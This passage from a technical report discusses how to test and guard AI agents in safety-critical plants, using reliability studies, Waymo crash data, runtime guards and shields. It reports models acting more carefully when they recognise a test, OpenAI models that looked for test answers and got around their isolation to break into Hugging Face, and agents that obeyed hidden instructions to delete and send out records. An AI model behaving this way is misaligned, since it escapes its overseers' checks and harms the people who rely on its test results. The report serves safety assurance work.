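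The reactor's owner could probably accept that delay for alarm diagnosis, and investigators could then reproduce the agent's answers exactly. Without the change, testing might not represent an emergency well. If ten plants shared one server and a regional power cut stopped the cooling at all of them, the server would be much busier than it was during testing. However, reproducible answers can still be wrong, and rewording a log entry might still change them.

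Testers who leave the variation in place should be careful how they report repeated runs. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt is almost certain to succeed at least once in five attempts, but has only a 59% chance of succeeding all five times. An operator gets one answer in an emergency, so a figure for "at least one success" would be misleading. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combines repeated runs with reworded tasks and deliberate faults in the agent's tools.

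### The Princeton study of agent reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, the share of tasks it completes correctly. They looked at how people judge reliability in aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control, and drew four dimensions of reliability from those fields. They divided these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

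| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Action types | Whether the runs use the same mix of actions |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether the actions come in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | Whether the cost, time and number of calls stay similar |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy remains when tools fail or time out |
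| Robustness | Environment | How much accuracy remains when data formats or tool names change |
| Robustness | Prompt | How much accuracy remains when testers reword the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether stated confidence is higher for successes than for failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together, from the squared gap between confidence and outcome |
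| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen |

To measure outcome consistency, the researchers score each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four out of five runs scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three out of five scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five scores 1, the maximum, because a user can predict that it will fail.

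Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent deals with an airline's customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 τ-bench tasks, so the researchers used the other 26.

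Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers also gave it five rewordings of each task, changed the format of its tools and data, and injected faults with a probability of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another model, GPT-4o, looked for broken rules and graded the harm.

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. They left safety out so that good average behaviour could not hide a rare disaster.

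A high reliability score doesn't mean that an agent can do the job. In the table of GAIA results in Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark*, accuracy ranges from 12.9% to 79.2%, but reliability only from 0.69 to 0.85. An agent with 25.7% accuracy has the same reliability, 0.82, as one with 76.2%. The least and most accurate agents both score 0.84 on outcome consistency. The small range of reliability scores may also understate progress, since a rise from 0.70 to 0.85 would halve the distance to a perfect score.

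Leaving out safety also hides a large improvement. On τ-bench, Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude 3 Haiku* reports 20.5% accuracy and a reliability of 0.70 for that early model, while the leaderboard's *GPT-5.2* reports 60.3% and 0.81 for the later one. The share of tasks completed without breaking a rule rose from 36% for Claude 3 Haiku to 95% for GPT-5.2. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models.

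The agents handled failed tools well, but many were sensitive to rewording, especially on GAIA. They tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to do a task.

For the reactor, the results on confidence matter most. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination improved on only one of the benchmarks. If the agent is right about 90% of alarm floods and always states a confidence of 90%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the operator decide which diagnoses to check. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was about as useful as a random number for identifying correct answers.

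Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from accuracy, because accuracy guarantees reliability only when it is perfect. Two agents could each be right 90% of the time, with one failing only on floods that begin with a power cut and the other failing at random. The owner could give those floods to the operator and use the first agent for everything else, but could not do the same with the second.

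The study is good evidence that accuracy alone is a poor guide, but it cannot show that any agent is fit for a safety function. If an agent had passed all 130 runs on the 26 airline tasks, that would have shown with 95% confidence only that its failure rate was below about one in 44. Even that figure assumes independent runs, and five runs of the same task are not independent. The researchers used only one kind of agent software for each benchmark, and some of GPT-4o's harm ratings may be wrong. They also note that running agents at temperature zero may make them look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

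### How ability falls as required reliability rises

METR, one of the organisations that analysed the Hugging Face attack, compares models differently, by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on tasks, most of them in software, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. The agents succeed less often as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the results. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

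For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. On METR's type of curve, these figures make the odds of success inversely proportional to task length, with odds of 1 to 1 at 60 minutes and 4 to 1 at 15 minutes. The last three rows of the table extend the same curve to higher success rates.

| Required success rate | Odds of success | Longest task |
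|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 15 minutes |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 6 minutes 40 seconds |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 36 seconds |
| 99.5% | 199 to 1 | 18 seconds |

The last row shows the reactor's limit of one failure in 200 demands. A model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person an hour would meet that limit only on tasks that take a person 18 seconds or less, which is long enough to read a gauge and write down the number.

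This is a useful warning but not a measurement, because METR's curve rests on a couple of hundred tasks, too few to estimate a one-in-200 failure rate well. METR's first estimates of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, in late 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Extending that flatter curve to 99.5% gives about two seconds, although few people would expect the newer model to be worse at simple tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a longer 50% horizon does not show how a model performs at the failure rates that safety functions require. An owner has to measure failure rates directly, on the plant's own tasks.

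### Expert review and supervised service

Experienced operators can notice problems that no automatic score covers. For example, the agent might name the right cause but suggest confirming it by reading a gauge beside a leaking pipe. Reviewers are worse at predicting a system's behaviour from its explanations.

Hale (2026), in *Understanding How AI Performs in High-Risk Situations*, describes tests in which a University of Florida team asked language models to plan a drone's route through a windy city, choose investments and assess patients for treatment. The team cleared the models' memory and repeated the questions hundreds of times. The models' assessments stayed very consistent, and a model that took more risks in one task tended to take more in the others. Human experts also ranked the models' appetite for risk from anonymised records of the models' decisions, but their rankings differed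 significantly from the models' actual behaviour.

These tests measured attitudes to risk rather than how often choices ended badly, so they give no failure rate for a drone or a hospital. But they suggest that the reactor's operators might choose a reckless model because its explanations sounded careful. The owner should therefore compare the reviewers' grades with the results of following the model's advice in simulation.

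The next step is shadow mode, which connects the agent to live data from the plant without showing anyone its diagnoses at the time. Operators work as usual, and engineers later compare the diagnoses with the causes they found. This tests the agent on real events without letting it mislead anyone, but it is slow. Showing with 95% confidence that the agent dangerously misdiagnoses fewer than one flood in 100 requires 299 floods with no dangerous misdiagnosis. If the reactor has one flood a week, collecting that many takes nearly six years. Fifty similar plants could collect them in about six weeks, provided that their floods are alike enough to count together.

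Shadow mode also can't show how operators will respond to the agent's advice. Once the agent starts advising them, the software could ask operators for their own diagnosis before showing the agent's, and record whether they change theirs. The owner would then learn how often the advice corrects a mistake and how often it causes one. There may be no time for this step in a fast emergency, so it suits drills and slower events.

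### Waymo's crash record

The strongest field evidence for a system that has to use judgement comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its latest analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026. About 92 million of those miles were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

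Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of fault. It reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or worse, 357 fewer in which an airbag opened, and 841 fewer that injured anyone. The counts in the table are calculated from these differences and Waymo's percentages. The 95% confidence intervals are rough because they don't include uncertainty in the human crash rate.

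| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag opened | 435 | 78 | 82% | 78% to 86% |
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% | 79% to 84% |

Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the difference. A larger concern is that Waymo did the analysis. However, a journal has accepted Waymo's paper on its first 56.7 million miles, which found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. According to Quartz (2026), the research also includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re, and federal safety authorities receive the crash reports.

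The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. Companies report tiny bumps that human drivers would ignore, so the researchers read 736 reports of crashes involving automated vehicles and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that, over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer. Waymo also had 81% fewer crashes with injuries, which is very close to its own figure.

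Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4% higher in Austin. A good record in one city may not carry over fully to the next, so a company should check each new city separately.

The comparison also applies only to the conditions in which Waymo drives. Quartz notes that the cars stay on urban roads that the company has already mapped. In May 2026, Waymo stopped using freeways in Phoenix and other cities until it could improve how the cars handle construction sites, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Data*. So the record is evidence for judgement within a limited operating domain. The comparison is also with the average human driver, who is easier to beat than the "careful and competent" driver in British law.

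Waymo has not yet driven far enough to show much about deaths. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so average drivers would be involved in roughly three deaths over Waymo's distance. By the zero-failure formula, a fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below that average. Waymo has driven further than that, but in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of one of its cars, fell into the road and died after another car hit him and drove off.

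The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include this death. Even if it were the only death in 271 million miles, a fleet exactly as deadly as the national average would have no more than one death over that distance about 16% of the time. The national average is also a doubtful benchmark, because many deaths happen on fast rural roads where Waymo does not drive. The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but the fall in deaths could be larger or smaller than 95%.

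Crash rates are also a poor guide to a fault that affects every car at once, such as the one that left Waymo vehicles stationary during a power cut. And Waymo has changed its software many times over these miles, so the latest version has driven only some of them.

### Models that recognise a test

A test predicts a system's behaviour in service only if the system behaves the same way during the test. Developers can design ordinary software to behave differently when tested. Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

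A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because tests have features that ordinary work lacks, such as tidy problems and invented company names. In a 2025 experiment, Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would give the test transcript the higher rating about 83% of the time. The figure for people was 92%, and guessing would give 50%.

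A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would in service. But if it is more careful during tests, its failure rate will be higher in service than in testing, and more testing will not reveal the difference. It is also dangerous for an agent to mistake a real alarm flood for a drill, because it might then give careless advice. Some agents have gone beyond recognising a test and looked for the answers, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face.

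The reactor's owner can reduce the problem by making tests and real work look the same. Engineers could replay old alarm floods through the same connection as live data, at unannounced times, with real instrument names and untidy log entries. The display would have to hide these replays from the operator. Shadow mode avoids most of the problem, since the events are real and the agent has little to distinguish them from later service. Neither method covers severe accidents. The owner has to simulate these, and a simulated accident is probably the easiest test to recognise.

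### Keeping the evidence valid after an update

Suppose the supplier replaces the agent's language model. On 500 recorded floods, the old version was right 450 times and the new one is right 465 times. The gain of 15 may consist of 35 corrected mistakes and 20 new ones. The operators have learned where the old version goes wrong, but they won't expect the new mistakes. The owner should therefore compare the two versions case by case, starting with the floods that only the old version diagnosed correctly.

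Repeated updates also make a pass less reliable. If the supplier submits 14 versions right at the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing a fresh test, there is about an even chance that at least one will pass. If the tests reuse the same floods, the developers may gradually adjust the system to suit them. The owner should keep some recorded floods secret, add new ones regularly and count the failed attempts.

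The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with updates to medical devices through predetermined change control plans. Congress gave it explicit authority to approve such plans in December 2022, and the agency finalised guidance for devices that use AI two years later. A manufacturer submits the plan together with the device, before making any of the changes. The plan has three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes, such as retraining software that reads scans on images from a new type of scanner.
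2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update reaches users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will control the risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. The device must keep its intended use. Any change outside the plan may need a new review.

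The reactor's owner could agree a similar plan with the supplier. The plan might allow a retrained model with the same inputs and advisory role, if the new version makes no dangerous mistake on 299 unseen floods and then spends two months in shadow mode. The old version would stay installed so operators could return to it. The plan would not cover connecting the new model to the quench valve, however well it scored.

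Such a plan works best when the supplier knows what it is changing. A company that retrains a scan reader on new images can describe the change quite precisely. But a plant that rents a general-purpose model from an AI developer may learn only that a new version is available, and nobody may be able to list how its behaviour has changed. The plant's owner should therefore insist on a version that changes only with the plant's agreement. The contract should also specify how long the developer will keep that version running, because withdrawing it would force an update even if the tests were incomplete.

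## Running a judgement system behind a bounded guard

Testing can show how often the reactor's agent is right, but not that the agent is safe enough to control a dangerous process alone. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast two ways to address this problem. Developers can try to make the AI trustworthy through careful training, built-in restrictions and automated checks on the model. Alternatively, engineers can trust the AI as little as possible and put a guard between it and the equipment. A guard is a simpler, separately verified system that blocks or replaces another system's unsafe actions during operation.

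For example, an AI system might fly an unmanned aircraft that is considered safe as long as it stays inside an agreed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect that the aircraft is about to leave, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. Neither uses AI, so engineers can verify both by established methods. Engineers had already used similar arrangements for purchased software of uncertain origin.

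Designers can combine the two approaches, but they must then decide how much to rely on the AI's own good behaviour in the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to rely on it very little, because large trained models are so poorly understood. They accept that this is not always possible, since some guards need AI themselves, for instance to recognise a pedestrian.

### Switching to a backup in time

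A widely used design for guards is the Simplex architecture. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe its parts. A capable controller does the job, and it can be a neural network, a complicated program or a person. A backup controller only has to keep the system safe. A monitor watches the system, and a switch decides which controller's command reaches the equipment. They repeat these steps many times a minute or even many times a second:

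1. The capable controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the system out of harm from that state.
4. If so, the switch passes the command on unchanged. Otherwise, it discards the command and puts the backup in control.

The monitor passes only commands that lead to a state from which the backup can still recover. So when it rejects a command, the system is still in such a state, and the backup can take over. This argument does not depend on how the capable controller works, so engineers can replace that controller without proving the guard correct again.

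The monitor must compare the prediction with the safe range, not with the accident itself. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour, which has not crashed yet but can no longer brake in time. Similarly, when the reactor is at 100 °C, it is too late for the quench to work.

Engineers can work out the whole safe range in advance if the system is simple. For more complicated systems, a computer can simulate the backup's actions from each predicted state and check that they lead to a safe state, such as a car stopped on the hard shoulder. Longer simulations are less reliable, because small errors in the model build up.

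Simulation also lets engineers use an unverified backup. Suppose a neural network plans emergency routes for a drone, and a separate program checks each route in simulation before the drone needs it. If the network fails to find a new safe route, the drone can follow the last one that passed the check. Engineers then have to verify the checking program and its model of the drone, but not the network.

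The designers also have to decide when the capable controller gets control back. If it does so as soon as the system is safe again, control may pass back and forth repeatedly, wearing out valves or motors. Keeping the backup in control until some further condition is met avoids this, but interrupts the work for longer.

### Shields and barrier functions

A shield is a list of the actions a controller may take in each state. At the reactor, while the hatch is open, a shield could allow the agent to write a log entry but not to open the feed valve. If the agent proposes a forbidden action, the shield blocks it, and the software can ask the agent for another. Researchers also use shields while a system is learning by trial and reward, so that it can learn to avoid accidents without causing them.

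A list works well for a small number of separate states and actions. For continuous quantities such as speed, engineers can use a control barrier function. This is a formula h for the safety margin, which is positive inside the safe range and zero at its edge. The guard permits a command only if it satisfies the barrier inequality:

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a function that is zero when h is zero and grows as h grows. A simple choice is α(h) = kh, with k a positive constant. The margin can then shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and it cannot shrink once it reaches zero.

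Consider a car that drives straight at a wall. Let d be its distance from the wall, v its speed and b the hardest braking it can manage. It needs v²/(2b) to stop, so it is safe when 2bd is at least v², and a suitable margin is h = 2bd − v². If the car accelerates at u, the margin changes at a rate of −2v(b + u). Putting this into the inequality gives the greatest acceleration the guard allows:

u ≤ k(2bd − v²)/(2v) − b

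The table shows the result for a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with b = 4 m/s² and k = 1 per second. A negative value means the car has to brake.

| Distance from the wall | Greatest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|
| 60 m | 4.5 m/s² |
| 50 m | 1.8 m/s² |
| 40 m | −0.8 m/s² |
| 30 m | −3.5 m/s² |
| 28.1 m | −4 m/s² |

If the driver's command is within the limit, the guard passes it on. Otherwise, it substitutes the nearest allowed acceleration. A Simplex guard with full braking as its backup would not intervene on the same car until about 28 m, and would then brake as hard as possible. The barrier function intervenes earlier and more gently, though a larger k would make it act later and more abruptly.

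The guarantee depends on the brakes being at least as strong as assumed. On a wet road where they could slow the car at only 3 m/s², a car that began full braking 28.1 m from the wall would hit it at 27 km/h. The method also requires a suitable formula for the margin, and Hobbs and colleagues call finding a large enough safe range the key challenge. Finding one takes a line of algebra for one car and one wall, but the usual methods do not scale well to complex systems.

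### The US Air Force's ground-collision guard

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

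Auto GCAS works like a Simplex guard with a human pilot as the capable controller. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the system predicts the aircraft's path from GPS and altitude data and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is likely, it warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at five times the force of gravity and hands control back. The F-16 version has only this manoeuvre, so its designers could test it thoroughly. Pilots also already knew it from their training.

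The designers gave the system three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. "Do no harm" means, for example, that the system must not exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot. It also must not act during aerial refuelling, or when equipment it depends on has failed. A faulty navigation unit could otherwise lead it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. "Do not interfere" means that pilots can still fly low and in close formation, and can switch the system off.

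The collision-avoidance system puts preventing collisions last among its priorities because it cannot protect pilots who have disabled it. Hobbs and colleagues cite one pilot's view that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch it off. To find out how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

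In development tests that ended in 2010, the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If the tests were independent and representative, the zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence that fewer than about one recovery in 557 fails. This does not show that the system prevents every crash. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that 75% of F-16 deaths result from flying a working aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of these deaths.

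The number of confirmed saves has risen since the system entered service in 2014. Shapiro reported four by May 2016. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the most recent of these saves in July 2020. Lockheed Martin's undated page *Auto GCAS* gives the highest count, 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force is still extending the system on the F-16, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

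These counts come from organisations that developed or use the system, and they exclude crashes it failed to prevent. Still, a save is fairly easy to confirm from cockpit recordings, as in the Arizona case. In that case, Auto GCAS did not need to detect that the student had fainted, so the record is good evidence that a simple guard can rescue a controller whose failures nobody can predict in detail.

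Hitting the ground is also a hazard unusually suitable for a guard, because the ground does not move and a computer can store a map of it. Other aircraft are harder to avoid because they move. Before flight tests planned for the summer of 2022, the Air Force Research Laboratory said that a system for both hazards was technically ready but lacked a suitable data link for exchanging positions between aircraft.

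### Filters for language-model agents

A guard for a language-model agent has to filter the agent's calls to software tools, such as a call to delete a file. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) proposes a shield that does this. An engineer chooses a few yes-or-no facts that describe the situation, such as whether the agent has permission to write files and whether someone has confirmed the task. The shield lists the permitted calls for each combination of facts. It always permits the agent to halt, which hands control to a person.

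The guarantee concerns the chance that an agent causes an irreversible harm during a task of limited length. If the assumptions hold, that chance stays below a chosen budget for any agent behind the shield, even one that tries to cause harm. To calculate it, Baheri and Wei work backwards from the end of the task:

V_k(s) = the largest value, over all permitted actions a, of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{k−1}(s′)

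V_k(s) is the greatest chance of harm from state s with k steps left, and P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a leads from s to the next state s′. V_0(s) is 1 if harm has happened and 0 otherwise. The true values of P are unknown, so the method estimates them from logs of past tasks and assumes the worst values consistent with those logs. An algorithm then removes permitted actions until the worst-case chance of harm from the starting state is within the budget.

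This caution requires a lot of data. Suppose the logs cover 100 combinations of situation and action, and one combination occurred 1,000 times without harm. If the engineers have listed harm as one of its two possible outcomes, their formula still puts the chance of harm next time at up to 6.4%, with 95% confidence across all 100 combinations. Lowering that limit to 0.5% would take about 166,000 harmless occurrences. In practice, the shield can meet a strict budget only by forbidding almost every action that might lead to harm.

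The assumptions would be hard to meet at the reactor, as the table shows.

| Assumption | At the reactor |
|---|---|
| The chosen facts include everything that affects what happens next | Difficult, because the reaction also depends on how much unreacted ingredient is in the vessel |
| Harm is permanent | True of an accident |
| The agent can always stop, and stopping is safe | Often false during a batch, because the reaction continues |
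| The surroundings respond in the same way whichever agent acts | Likely for valves, less so for operators |
| Engineers have listed every possible result of each action | Difficult, because a valve might stick half open |

Baheri and Wei tested the shield in two environments they built. In one, a grid of 49 squares, the agent had to reach the opposite corner without entering a dangerous block in the middle, and its moves sometimes slipped. They set a risk budget of 10%. The shield certified a risk of at most 7.2%, and the true worst case was 0.9%. Across 200 sets of logs, the true risk never exceeded the certified figure or the budget.

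The other environment was a simulated file system. The agent had to get confirmation and then change a protected file, but in 39 of every 150 runs it also received a hidden instruction to delete records and send them out. The researchers tested a scripted agent and six versions of Qwen2.5, a family of small language models with openly available weights. Without the shield, some agents never caused harm, while others caused harm in up to 84.7% of runs. With it, no agent caused harm in any of the 1,050 runs.

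The largest of these models followed the hidden instruction in most attacked runs. The shield blocked every forbidden deletion, and the model's success rate stayed at 55.3%. For a middle-sized model, the shield raised success from 3.3% to 38.7%. This model tended to change permissions before getting confirmation, and it went back for confirmation after the shield blocked the change. The smallest model, at its most predictable setting, never completed the task but always stopped safely.

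Observing no harm in 1,050 runs implies an average harm rate below 0.29% with 95% confidence, but only for these agents in this small file system. The guarantee also covers more capable agents if its assumptions still hold. However, a more capable agent might find an effect of a tool that the engineers never listed, much as OpenAI's models got around their isolation before they reached Hugging Face. A test on logs can show that the chosen facts are incomplete, but passing it doesn't prove that they are complete. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact about confirmation, their test detected the problem in four of the seven cases it could check.

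Wider evidence on agent filters is less encouraging. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and found that filtering during operation was the most mature way to enforce safety, but that its guarantees covered only single steps or short sequences. In one study of household agents, filtering reduced unsafe actions by 65%. In another study, which used τ-bench and its airline customer-service tasks, a filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe ways to proceed. In most settings, they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely.

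The shield in the file system may have done better because it took whole sequences into account, or because a small simulation offers few ways to cause harm. The τ-bench result also comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give most of the field's main claims their lowest rating for certainty. They consider writing the rules the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language, and at most about a third of the translations had the right meaning.

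Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single filter can be enough. Their example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms and bring water if someone needs it. Software can compare the plan with the instructions before the robot moves, but it cannot check whether a room is open until it has information about the building. It can check the robot's speed and distance from people only while the robot is moving.

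Bensalem and colleagues are right that these checks need information that becomes available at different times. But one program could make all three checks, as they partly concede when they say that a single component would have to reproduce the three stages internally. An owner needs each check to happen once its information is available. At the reactor, this means comparing the agent's plan with the approved recipe before the batch, weighing the vessel before heating it, and watching the temperature throughout.

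### How much work the reactor's guard can take

The proof that a guard works with any controller applies only to a guard that never fails. A real guard sometimes fails, so the number of accidents also depends on how often the controller creates danger. Hobbs and colleagues therefore say that a guard is no substitute for some confidence in the system it guards.

The reactor's relief valve fails to open one time in 100, and wear in the trip's hardware makes it fail on 0.0044 of demands. If a proof has ruled out mistakes in the trip's design, an overheating event leads to an accident with probability 0.01 × 0.0044 = 0.000044. The tolerable rate is 0.00001 accidents a year, so the limit on demands from all causes is

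0.00001 / 0.000044 = about 0.23 a year

Cooling failures already produce 0.2 demands a year. The table shows how different agents would affect the accident rate if they supervised batches with the same trip and valve in place.

| Agent | Demands a year | Average time between accidents | Accident rate compared with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 114,000 years | 0.9 times |
| Prevents three in four cooling failures and causes no overheating | 0.05 | 455,000 years | 0.2 times |
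| Prevents three in four cooling failures but causes one overheating in five years | 0.25 | 91,000 years | 1.1 times |
| Prevents none and causes one overheating a year | 1.2 | 19,000 years | 5.3 times |

With the same guard, the plant could therefore become four times safer or six times more dangerous, depending on how good the agent is. Even an agent that prevented most cooling failures would miss the target if it caused one overheating in five years.

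If the agent gets no credit for preventing cooling failures, it could cause at most 0.027 demands a year, or one in 37 years. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 110 years of operation without such a demand, or just over two years at 50 similar plants. Without any guard, the owner would need about 300,000 years of operation to show that the agent itself caused no more than one accident in 100,000 years. The owner still needs evidence with a guard, but it becomes feasible to collect. A new version of the agent would not affect the proof of the trip, but the owner would need new evidence of how often that version causes demands.

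The calculation also assumes that the trip handles overheating caused by the agent as well as it handles a cooling failure. If the agent chose a feed rate that heated the contents faster than 3 °C a minute, the trip could act too late, leaving only the relief valve. The target would allow such an event at most once in 1,000 years, so the fixed limits on the agent's set-points have to prevent it.

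Owners can also reduce demands by adding a milder guard that acts earlier. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, nuclear plants usually have a limitation system between the normal controls and the emergency shutdown, which brings the plant back within limits while keeping it running. At the reactor, a limiter could close the feed valve at 86 °C, before the trip acts at 93 °C. If it stopped nine in ten of the overheating events that the worst agent in the table caused, total demands would fall from 1.2 to 0.3 a year. That would still be above the limit, so the agent would have to improve too.

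### Where a guard does not help

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, so it never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same software's output could have had a perfect formula for braking distance but no reliable predicted path to apply it to.

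A guard with simple radar and emergency brakes avoids this dependence on AI, but protects against only some dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a classification of human drivers' accidents with 37 categories, of which forward collisions are only a part. A crude guard can also brake for harmless objects. In their example, a car's AI recognises a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, but the emergency system detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. A guard with its own AI could respond more sensibly, but nobody could verify it to the same standard as the simple guard.

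Sometimes the owner can change the operation so that a simple guard is enough. For example, a driverless shuttle bus on a fenced track does not need to recognise pedestrians among traffic. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest using several simple guards, each for particular conditions. Radar with emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while longer-range cameras that don't use AI could control speed on a motorway. The car would then need to detect reliably which conditions it was in.

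Even a simple guard can fail if it shares a sensor with the system it guards. Suppose the reactor's cooling loop and its trip use the same thermometer, and once in 100 years it sticks at 80 °C while the contents heat up. The loop does not increase the cooling, and the trip does not open the quench, so only the relief valve can prevent an accident. With a 0.01 chance that the valve fails, this fault alone would cause 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year, ten times the tolerable rate. The trip needs its own thermometer, preferably of a different kind.

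A guard also needs somewhere safe to take the system. A car can usually stop, but an aeroplane in flight can't, so its backup may have to circle at a safe height. If an aircraft has separate guards against hitting the ground and leaving its permitted airspace, climbing to avoid a hill may take it out of that airspace. Hobbs and colleagues describe one system that deals with the most critical danger first, and may therefore leave the permitted airspace to avoid the ground.

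Stopping a language-model agent partway through a procedure can leave the plant in a worse state than before it started, for example if the agent has opened only one of two valves. Before each step, the guard should check that an operator could safely take over if the agent stopped immediately afterwards. If a procedure has no safe handover point partway through, the agent should not start it.

Finally, a guard that checks one step at a time can miss harm that builds over many steps. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing driving filters focus on immediate dangers such as collisions. These filters do not usually check whether a command leaves the vehicle able to finish its route, for instance within its remaining budget.

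Suppose the agent at the reactor is allowed to feed in up to 10 kg of an ingredient a minute and to run the vessel as cool as 70 °C, where the reaction uses only 5 kg a minute. If it does both, each set-point is within its limit, but after an hour the vessel holds 300 kg of unreacted ingredient. If the agent then returns the temperature to 80 °C, which is also allowed, the surplus could react all at once and produce more heat than the cooling can remove. The owner can prevent this by limiting the amount of unreacted ingredient as well as the feed rate. A controller could estimate that amount from the weight fed in and the heat carried away by the cooling water. But engineers have to decide in advance which totals to limit, so the guard will still miss combinations nobody has thought of.

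## Measuring and reducing the costs of rigidity

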